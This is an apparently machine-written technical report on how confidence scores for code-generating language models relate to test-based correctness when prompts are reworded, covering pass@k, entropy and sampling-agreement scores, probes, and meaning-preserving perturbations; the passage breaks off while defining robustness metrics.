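# Model confidence and code correctness when the prompt is reworded: why they diverge and how to report both

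## How code models produce programs and how the programs are tested

A code-generating language model takes a description of a programming task and writes source code for it. The model gives a probability to each piece of text it produces, and researchers read high probabilities as confidence. To measure correctness, they run the finished program on test cases and record whether it passes. A change in the wording of the request, even a typing error, can shift one measurement without changing the other, or move them in opposite directions, so confidence cannot reliably stand in for test results. A reliable substitute would be useful because, as Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tests are often incomplete, expensive or missing when a programmer has to decide whether to trust some code.

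### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words and, in code, also brackets, operators and runs of spaces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, which here are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function converts the logits by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

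To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The prompt, which is the text the user supplies, is the start of this growing context. Every probability depends on the prompt and all the tokens written so far, so a changed word in the prompt can alter any later distribution, and one different token early in a program can change the rest of it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the loop stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its time or token limit. The evaluator then extracts the program from the output.

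Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The log-probability of a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1 and negative otherwise. For example, 0.44 becomes −0.82, and 0.77 becomes −0.26. The probability of writing "all the" is the product of the two probabilities, about 0.34, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, −1.08. Logarithms are practical because, as Jurafsky explains in his lecture slides, a long product of small numbers can underflow (become too small for the computer to represent), whereas a sum of logarithms stays manageable. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, the probability of a 200-token program is only about 0.000035.

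Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can read all these numbers. With a commercial model, access depends on the provider. OpenAI offers a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, but according to its *Create chat completion* reference page, support for settings can differ by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. Much of the research on token probabilities therefore uses open-weight models, often small ones.

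### Greedy decoding and temperature

A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose which token to write. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the example above "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen and "that" has an 8% chance.

The software adjusts the draw with a setting called temperature, dividing every logit by it before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Division by zero is impossible, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0, and "temperature 0" has become the usual name for greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.1, the recorded probability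 of "all" can be either 0.44 or 0.95, depending on whether it was recorded before or after the temperature adjustment.

Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding makes ordinary prose generic and repetitive, so people mostly prefer sampling. Greedy decoding may be less of a problem for code. *EVALOOOP* (2025) compared the two methods on a robustness test in which a model repeatedly turns a task into code and the code back into a description. Across 13 models, the models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Since performance was nearly the same, the study used greedy decoding because its results are easier to reproduce.

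Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's output easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He reports sending the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the cause to the server, which processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. That is enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. After he replaced the relevant routines with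 ones that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. So if a program changes when someone rewords the prompt, the rewording may not be the cause, even at temperature 0.

### Grading by tests

Early work graded a generated program by comparing its text with a reference solution. But programs with very different text can do the same thing, and changing a single character can change what a program does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach using BLEU, a score for overlapping wording borrowed from machine translation, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

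HumanEval tests generated programs by running them. It contains 164 short Python tasks, each with a function's name and inputs, a description in English, and a suite of tests (7.7 per task on average). A test calls the function with some input and compares the result with the expected one. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. HumanEval's developers wrote the tasks by hand because their model had learned from public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many existing exercises. They ran the programs in an isolated environment because the generated code was unchecked and might harm the machine.

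A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and how likely that is depends on the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, where the task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements, but its last step converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep its contents in order. The original test inputs happened not to expose the mistake, but an added input did.

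Liu's team then generated new tests for the whole benchmark, raising the average per task from 9.6, by their count, to 764, and called the result HumanEval+. Measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on how many attempts the models had. Two open-weight models that had trailed ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones. A pass rate therefore depends on the test suite, and some programs counted as passing in older studies would fail today's tests.

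### Pass@1 and pass@k

When a model samples, the same prompt can produce a passing program on one attempt and a failing one on the next, so each task has its own chance of success. Chen and colleagues estimated the chance that a single program from Codex, their 12-billion-parameter model, would pass on three HumanEval tasks as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest task asked for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list.

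Pass@1 is this chance averaged over all the tasks. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k programs passes. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs for each task and see whether any of them works, but the result then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each task

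pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a task and two of them pass. The pass@2 estimate is the probability that two programs drawn at random from the five include at least one that passes. There are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failing programs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of programs that passed. If fewer than k programs failed, every draw of k programs includes a passing one, so the estimate is 1.

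The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased. If p is the true chance that one program passes, then any particular set of k independent programs will all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of such sets in which every program failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove that using the 0.4 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64, produces estimates that are too low on average. That calculation in effect puts the first program back before drawing the second, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

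Pass@k scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per task. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depends on k. For a smaller version of the model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts help only if they differ from one another. Pass@1 is the natural choice for comparisons with confidence, since a confidence score applies to one program rather than a batch.

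Under greedy decoding, a model usually generates one program per task, which passes or fails. Pass@1 is then the fraction of tasks solved, and on HumanEval one task changing from pass to fail lowers it by 0.6 percentage points.

### One task in four wordings

Perturbing a prompt means changing it deliberately to see how the output changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the one behind HumanEval, listed 25 kinds of change in *NLPerturbator* and asked practitioners which ones occur when people request code. Of the 52 respondents with relevant experience, 96% recognised swapped synonyms and 50% recognised doubled words. More than 70% rejected the random scrambling of letters that some earlier robustness studies had relied on. The team kept 18 of the 25 kinds.

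HumanEval's task 16, `count_distinct_characters`, is short enough to use as an example in every later section. Its description begins "Given a string", and the table gives four ways to continue it. The first is the original, the second contains the mistake that *NLPerturbator* tested, and the other two are new to this report.

| Version | Wording after "Given a string" | Correct result for `xyzXYZ` |
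|---|---|---|
| Original | find out how many distinct characters (regardless of case) does it consist of | 3 |
| Typo | find out how many distinct characters (regardless of case) does it it consist of | 3 |
| Paraphrase | count its different characters, treating capital and small letters as the same | 3 |
| Changed requirement | find out how many distinct characters (treating capital and small letters as different) does it consist of | 6 |

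The prompt also contains two worked examples, in which `xyzXYZ` should give 3 and `Jerry` should give 4. The first three versions specify the same behaviour, but the fourth specifies a different one, so the result for `xyzXYZ` has to change to 6 to avoid contradicting the rest of the prompt.

StarCoder, an open-weight code model with 15.5 billion parameters, produced `return len(set(string.lower()))` from the original wording. This program is correct. It converts the string to lowercase, keeps one copy of each character and counts them. The model produced `return len(set(string))`, which omits the lowercase conversion, from the version with the doubled "it". This program returns 6 for `xyzXYZ`, although the prompt gives the answer as 3. Both programs return 4 for `Jerry`, so both would pass a test suite with only that input. The second program is wrong for the first three prompts but correct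 for the fourth.

This single pair of outputs is weak evidence. The group's experiments sampled at a temperature of 0.2, so another sample from the original prompt might also have omitted the conversion.

Some kinds of prompt changes affect the generated code more than others. *Code Roulette* (2025) compared code from altered prompts with code from the original prompts and found that similarity dropped much faster with typos than with synonyms or paraphrases. Less similar code is not necessarily worse, but in *Brittlebench* (2026), word-level changes to HumanEval prompts made scores collapse almost completely because models copied the altered words into their programs, which then would not run.

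Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original prompt in the running example leads to the one-line program with `lower()`, and that the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of the program's tokens, is 0.95. The paraphrase leads to a longer program that loops over the string and collects characters in a list. The model has to name that list, and `seen`, `chars` and `unique` would all work, so each gets a modest probability. A few such choices could lower the average to 0.81, even though both programs are correct.

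The typo can also do the reverse and change whether the program is correct while barely changing the model's average confidence. After the word `string` in the one-line program, the next token is either a full stop, which leads to `lower()`, or a closing bracket, which leaves it out. Suppose the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.6 and the bracket 0.4 under the original prompt, and the doubled "it" swaps these numbers. Greedy decoding then writes the correct program for one prompt and the wrong one for the other. Each program contains one token at 0.6 among others close to 1, so the two averages are nearly the same.

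A model can assign similar probabilities to a passing program and a failing one even when the prompt is not reworded. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two programs that CodeLlama, an open-weight model, wrote for the same task with similar average token probabilities. The program that compares every pair of elements in a list passes, while the one that compares only neighbouring elements fails. Over all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, the model's 56 passing programs had an average token probability of 0.962, and its 108 failing programs had 0.956.

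## What a confidence score for code measures

A programmer wants to know the probability that the finished program passes its tests, but most scores that researchers call confidence refer to something else. For example, a model may give a probability of 0.6 that a full stop comes after the word `string`. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token and sequence probabilities from confidence that a model states in words, and both of these from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these signals can match observed success rates while another from the same model does not, so a finding about "confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which score the researchers used.

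### Likelihoods and averages

Suppose a program has T tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_T. The sequence likelihood is their product:

sequence likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The product of a program's token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, writes exactly that text. A correct program that differs only in a variable name is a different text with its own probability. The product also shrinks as programs grow, so it is unsuitable for comparing a short program with a long one.

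There are two common ways to remove the effect of length:

normalised likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

average token probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

The first is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token had this probability, a program of the same length would have the same likelihood. It is not the probability of any natural event. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is the chance that the model would write the same token again if it redrew the one at a random position in the program.

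| Program | Sequence likelihood | Normalised likelihood | Average token probability | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 200 tokens at 0.95 | 0.000035 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.50 |

The first two programs have the same average token probability, but one is ten times as long, so its likelihood is about 10,000 times smaller. In the last program, one token has a probability of 0.5. That token lowers the average only from 0.990 to 0.985, even if it alone determines whether the program passes. The drop is about the same size as the 0.006 gap between CodeLlama's passing and failing programs on HumanEval+.

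### Do a few tokens carry the risk?

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the term "token fragility" to describe how a single flipped operator or off-by-one index can break a whole program. A reader can usually understand a sentence despite a wrong word, but a computer runs code as written. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) opens with a GPT-4o program for rotating the digits of a number, which fails because of a single `>=`. If the risk is concentrated in a few such places, average confidence hides it, because the average also includes brackets and spaces that were never in doubt.

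Some evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty is concentrated at meaningful points in code. *EARL* (2025) measured entropy, the spread of the model's probability over possible next tokens, at more than 210,000 tokens of code describing hardware circuits. Entropy was lowest in fixed grammar such as module headers and port lists, and highest in the code that determines when a circuit acts and under which conditions. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) found that the tokens four models got wrong consistently overlapped with the tokens they were uncertain about, and that many tokens in both groups were keywords.

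This suggests scoring a program by its least probable tokens. The simplest score is the lowest token probability, the smallest of p₁ to p_T. It is the chance that the model would choose the same token again if it resampled at that position. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also averages the K lowest probabilities, choosing K for each program at the point where the sorted probabilities level off.

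Entropy gives a related score. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Code Is More Than Text* takes the five largest values of H_t in a program and averages them. The result is not a probability. It is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the alternatives multiply. A token at 0.5 with one rival at 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If 50 rivals share the other half equally, the entropy is 2.65, although the token's own probability is the same.

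These scores tend to beat averages, often by a modest margin. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random passing program above a random failing one, with 0.5 for guessing. On C++, Java, Go and JavaScript tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, *Code Is More Than Text* reports an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 for top-five entropy and 0.51 to 0.62 for mean entropy. Results also vary by model. Over four Python benchmarks, top-five entropy averaged 0.73 with Qwen3-14B but only 0.59 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Lin and colleagues found the lowest token probability the best calibrated of five scores across 14 models. Their tasks were repairs and revisions, though, which are close to ideal for a lowest-token score because most of the output copies existing code and the few edited tokens matter most.

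Many low-probability tokens are harmless. Lin and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a low probability can mean that several continuations are correct, or that the correct one is unusual. Suppose each plausible list name in the looping version of `count_distinct_characters` gets a probability of about 0.3. The lowest token probability in that correct program is then about 0.3, against 0.6 for the one-line program that wrongly omits `lower()`, so a score based on the lowest token probability ranks the incorrect program higher.

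Comments show the same problem in real data. When *Code Is More Than Text* computed top-five entropy from code tokens alone, AUROC was 0.716. From comment tokens alone it was 0.375, which is worse than guessing, so programs whose comments had higher entropy were more likely to pass. Using all the tokens still gave the best result, 0.728.

Lin and colleagues tried to separate important doubt from harmless doubt by giving more weight to the tokens the model draws on most heavily (attends to) when it computes later ones. They reasoned that a mistake in such a token would spread. But in the retrieval study, attention fell mainly on delimiters and operators, while errors were concentrated in keywords, so attention may be a poor guide to which tokens matter. In Lin and colleagues' own comparison, the plain minimum did better than the weighted score.

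### Asking the model

Stated confidence at least refers to the right event, because the user asks how likely the program is to be correct and the model answers with a number or a phrase. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) offered the model six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converted them to numbers between 0 and 1. They also tested a hybrid called P(True), in which the model judges whether its program is correct and the score is the probability it gives to the token "True". Strictly, this is the probability of writing a word, although the word is about correctness.

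A model's stated confidence can have little to do with its token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open-weight models to answer multiple-choice questions, none involving code, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model had given to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. This is partly because both numbers cluster near the top of their scales, particularly in models trained to follow instructions, which leaves little variation to correlate. Those models were also more overconfident, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for models without that training.

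Stated confidence is especially uninformative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Its explanation is that a usable signal exists inside the model but is lost when the model states its confidence in words.

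For code, neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently the better score. When Gros and Devanbu asked GPT-4o to rate each line of its programs, the ratings identified faulty lines better than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.61. Bouchard and colleagues found that stated confidence was competitive for some models and close to guessing for others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better score can change with the measurement procedure even when the answers stay the same, which may explain why earlier studies disagree.

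The kind of correctness a study compares the score with also matters. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) treated token probability as the chance that generated code was secure and found an average gap of about 0.80 between confidence and the observed share of secure programs. Token probability does not measure the chance that code is secure, which makes such a large gap less surprising.

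### Agreement among sampled programs

Another approach is to ignore the programs' text and check whether they do the same thing. Researchers sample several programs from one prompt and group them by behaviour, so a loop and a one-line program count as agreeing if they return the same results. The confidence score then estimates the probability that two independently sampled programs behave alike.

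Suppose about 70% of a model's programs for `count_distinct_characters` convert the string to lowercase and the rest don't. Three recent methods would measure this split differently.

**Functional entropy.** Bouchard and colleagues generate one program by greedy decoding and ten more at temperature 1. The greedy program starts the first group. A second language model, the judge, then compares each remaining program with one representative of every existing group and decides whether the two would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. If the judge finds a match, the program joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. With P(C) as the share of programs in group C, and m as the number of extra samples,

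functional entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

confidence = 1 − functional entropy / log(m + 1)

If eight of the eleven programs convert to lowercase and three don't, functional entropy is 0.59 and confidence is 0.76. The confidence score applies to the whole batch, so a program from the smaller group also gets 0.76. Bouchard and colleagues also compute a functional equivalence rate, the share of extra samples that match the greedy program. Unlike confidence, this rate depends on the greedy program, and is 0.7 if that program converts to lowercase and 0.2 if it doesn't.

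They tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in three languages. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models. Minimum negentropy is a lowest-token score. It rescales the entropy of each token's leading candidates so that 1 means certainty, then takes the smallest value in the program.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised likelihood | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
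| Minimum negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Functional entropy has a clear lead in Python but very little in Java. Its performance depends heavily on the judge that groups the programs. Replacing the language-model judge with a model built to compare the meanings of English sentences put nearly all the programs in one group, and AUROC for Python fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models. The language-model judge also makes mistakes, mostly by separating equivalent programs, which makes the model that wrote them look less certain than it is. It misplaced 10% to 18% of Python programs and possibly as many as 45% of SQL queries.

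*Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) runs the programs instead of asking a judge. It samples 100 programs at temperature 1 and tests them on up to 20 inputs. Half the inputs are boundary cases such as zero, −1 and the empty list, and a language model writes the other half. The method doesn't require the correct outputs. It runs each program on each input and records the returned value, the type of error or a timeout. W_ij is the share of inputs on which programs i and j did the same thing. A program with a syntax error agrees with no other program, and two timeouts don't count as agreement.

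The table of W_ij values is a matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns. Dividing it by N, the number of programs, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N are never negative and add up to 1. They act roughly like the sizes of behavioural groups, and the uncertainty score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

U = −Σ λ_k ln λ_k / ln N

If all the programs agree, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and U is 0. If no two ever agree, every eigenvalue is 1/N and U is 1. With groups of 70 and 30 programs that disagree on every input, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3 and U is 0.13. But programs with and without `lower()` agree on some inputs, such as `Jerry`, for which both return 4. If the two groups agree on half the inputs, the eigenvalues become about 0.80 and 0.20, and U drops to 0.11. Groups assigned by a judge can't reflect this partial agreement.

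On HumanEval, Code-MUE's rank correlation with pass@1 was between −0.70 and −0.99 for eight models, where −1 would mean that greater uncertainty always went with a lower pass rate. A baseline that averaged token log-probabilities over the same samples had correlations between −0.02 and 0.09 for the seven models that supplied them. AUROC was 0.64 to 0.92 for Code-MUE and 0.45 to 0.62 for the baseline. These aren't comparable with the AUROC figures given earlier, because Ren and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passed. Their AUROC therefore measures how well a score picks out tasks the model can solve at all, which is easier to judge from 100 programs than from one. Sampling that many programs also takes a lot of compute. In a sensitivity test, 25 programs did nearly as well as 100 (an AUROC of 0.765 against 0.782), but five gave only 0.635.

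**Incoherence.** Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a score that comes with a proof. Draw two programs independently from the same prompt and one input from a chosen source of inputs. Incoherence, I, is the probability that the two outputs differ. The error, E, is the probability that one program's output differs from the correct one. Then

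I ≤ 2E

because two different outputs can't both be correct. The chance that they differ is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong. On the input `xyzXYZ`, 70% of the programs in the example return 3 and 30% return 6. Two programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error must be at least 0.21. In fact it is 0.30 under the original prompt, where 3 is correct. Under the changed requirement it would be 0.70, if the model went on writing the same mix of programs.

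Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They generated ten programs per task and compared their outputs on 1,000 inputs, made by randomly altering the benchmark's own. Disagreement between programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made some error. The proof that this method gives no false alarms assumes each input has exactly one correct output, and an ambiguous prompt can break that assumption. With GPT-4o, comparing two programs per task caught 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, and comparing 50 caught about 82%. The study compared incoherence with true error, so it doesn't show how incoherence would rank against token scores.

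### When every sample makes the same mistake

All three methods measure whether a model consistently produces code with the same behaviour, which can be the wrong behaviour. HumanEval's task 163 asks for the even digits between two integers. Ren and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently returned even integers instead, including 10 and 12. The example in the prompt fits both readings. Code-MUE's uncertainty was 0.0485, close to the minimum, but the pass rate was 0. The team suggests that code for finding even integers is more common in training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

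The inequality for incoherence holds in only one direction, so I can be 0 when E is 1. This isn't rare, since the average error was still 19% on MBPP tasks where Valentin and colleagues saw no disagreement, compared with 30% over all tasks. Drawing more samples won't reveal a mistake that appears in all of them. If the doubled "it" made every sample leave out `lower()`, functional entropy, Code-MUE and incoherence would all indicate complete certainty about a program that fails. Token probabilities don't reveal such a mistake either, since a model that always writes the same wrong code gives that code a high probability.

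Agreement can also be misleadingly low. For another HumanEval task, a model kept writing programs that had the right logic but timed out on large inputs because they counted through every number with n digits. Code-MUE treats two timeouts as disagreement, so its uncertainty score was high even though the programs' text was nearly identical.

### Hidden states and single lines

A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states from programs they have already tested. The probe then estimates whether a new program will pass its tests, which is the outcome that matters. Its estimates become less reliable as new programs differ more from the training examples.

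Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on four open-weight models. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, but the probes performed worse on realistic software projects.

Where researchers read the hidden state affects what a probe can measure. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists the last token and the average over the whole response as the usual choices. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, and still finds a signal after controlling for prompt length. That probe gives the same score to every program sampled from one prompt, so it can predict that a task will be hard for the model but can't distinguish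 passing programs from failing ones for the same task.

Difficulty may account for much of what other probes detect too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which isn't specific to code, notes that answers tend to be wrong when they are long or have low token confidence. When answers were compared across questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, though they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

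Localized scores apply to a line or token instead of a whole program. To build a test set, Gros and Devanbu asked stronger models to repair failing programs with as few changes as possible, then marked every changed token as faulty. The event is that a line survives this minimal repair. They compared four ways of estimating it:

- the lowest token probability in the line
- agreement with five further samples, measured by how many of them keep each token
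- the model's own stated confidence in the line
- a probe that reads hidden states from a model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters

For GPT-4o's programs, AUROC was 0.61 for token probability, 0.72 for agreement, 0.75 for stated confidence, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the two probes. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it was 0.55 for token probability and 0.82 and 0.83 for the probes. These probes were trained on other examples from the same benchmarks. When Gros and Devanbu held out RepoCod, a benchmark drawn from popular GitHub projects, the probes' AUROC on GPT-4o's code fell to 0.66 and 0.63. Agreement among samples, which needs no training, reached 0.75 on the same projects.

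## What counts as correct when the prompt has changed

Researchers judge a confidence score by whether high-scoring programs pass their tests. Test results are harder to interpret when the prompt has changed, because a failure may mean that the new wording led the model to make a mistake or that it changed the required behaviour. This raises three separate questions: whether the new prompt specifies the same behaviour as the old one, whether the program behaves as the new prompt specifies, and whether the tests would detect it if the program didn't.

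### When a failure is a faithful answer

Suppose the prompt for `count_distinct_characters` has no worked examples this time, and someone paraphrases the description as "Given a string, count its different characters". The paraphrase omits "regardless of case", though it reads like a fair summary. The program `return len(set(string))` follows this prompt but fails the original tests because it returns 6 for `xyzXYZ`. The same program was a mistake when the prompt contained a doubled "it", because that prompt still included the phrase about case.

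| Prompt | Program | Original tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled "it" | Without `lower()` | Fail on `xyzXYZ` | A mistake that the tests reveal |
| "Regardless of case" left out | Without `lower()` | Fail on `xyzXYZ` | A faithful answer that counts as a failure |
| Capital and small letters count as different | With `lower()` | Pass | A mistake that counts as a success |
| Doubled "it", with `Jerry` as the only test | Without `lower()` | Pass | A mistake that the tests miss |

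Whether a missing phrase changes the request also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt still includes the worked examples, a careful programmer could infer from `xyzXYZ` and its answer of 3 that case doesn't matter.

Constraints disappear this way in published work too. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) gives "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" as requests with ostensibly the same intent. The second doesn't mention SQL, so a query in another database language would satisfy it.

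Even the original prompt may be unclear. Liu and colleagues, who built HumanEval+, note that benchmark descriptions often leave out which inputs are allowed or how the code should handle errors. A capable model can then interpret the task differently from the person who wrote the tests, and its code can be marked wrong as a result.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

Most robustness studies use changes meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, so their results depend on the meaning staying the same. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of this kind, applied about 30 kinds of automatic change to descriptions, function names and partly written code, and used a parser to keep variable and type names in the descriptions unchanged. Five people compared 150 original prompts with their altered versions, and a majority judged the meaning exactly the same for 90%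 of the pairs. The other 10% matter when the effect under study is only a few percent. For example, one automatic synonym swap replaced "string" with "chain", which has no standard meaning in Python.

Chen and colleagues checked the prompts for *NLPerturbator* by hand. Two of the researchers independently read all of the roughly 12,000 altered prompts and recorded whether the software had made the intended kind of change and whether the result looked natural. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only 21% of the synonym swaps on HumanEval looked natural, and in one prompt an "odd" number had become "queer". The automatic paraphraser produced a genuine paraphrase for only 51% of the HumanEval prompts. The researchers rewrote the faulty prompts themselves, which must have removed many accidental changes of meaning, but neither of their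 labels covers whether the new prompt specifies the same program.

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, adapted ReCode's perturbations to Java, C++ and JavaScript and had two people rate 300 pairs for similarity in meaning. The average rating was about 0.95 out of 1, but kappa was only 0.06 to 0.26. The low kappa makes the 0.95 less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the raters disagreed much, because kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale.

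The same study measured similarity automatically, using a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists. In the Java prompts, typos from neighbouring keys scored 0.86 and synonym swaps scored 0.88, even though a bad synonym can easily change the task and a typo seldom does. A description missing only the words "regardless of case" would probably score well too, despite the lost requirement. A more direct check is whether the new prompt, read on its own, still requires the behaviour of a program known to be correct.

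### What stronger tests change

To build HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task, then altered these automatically to make up to 1,000 more. They compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of its 164 programs contained mistakes that the original tests had missed.

The team also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected the 31st of every month because of missing brackets. None of the original tests had exposed this bug. The team rewrote the reference solutions and added explicit input conditions to 83 tasks, so that no test would use an input the function wasn't meant to handle.

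Which tests a suite includes matters more than how many it has. GPT-4's pass rate was 78.0% on a reduced suite with about 16 tests per task, close to its result on the full suite. The most useful tests were ones that other models' programs had failed.

These results are from 2023 and the models are long out of date, but it is still an open question whether weak tests distort the measured effect of a rewording or only the pass rates. Rabbi and colleagues translated the HumanEval+ tests into their three languages and compared them with the older, smaller suites. In Java, the open-weight model Magicoder-7B solved 65% of tasks by the old tests and 45% when it had to succeed with all five altered versions of a description. By the new tests, it solved 63% and 42%. The relative drop was about 30% with the old tests and 33% with the new ones. On this evidence, weak tests inflate both pass rates but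 leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. For a single task, they can still hide a change completely, as happens with `Jerry`.

### Averages, worst cases and flips

The simplest measure of a perturbation's effect is relative degradation, which *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) defines as

relative degradation = (pass@1 original − pass@1 perturbed) / pass@1 original

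It is 0 if the pass rate stays the same and 1 if every program fails. A fall from 60% to 45% gives 0.25.

Wang and colleagues introduced measures that follow individual tasks. They make several variants of each prompt, usually five, and generate a program from each. With one program per prompt, the definitions are

robust pass = tasks solved with every variant / all tasks

robust relative = (tasks lost + tasks gained) / all tasks

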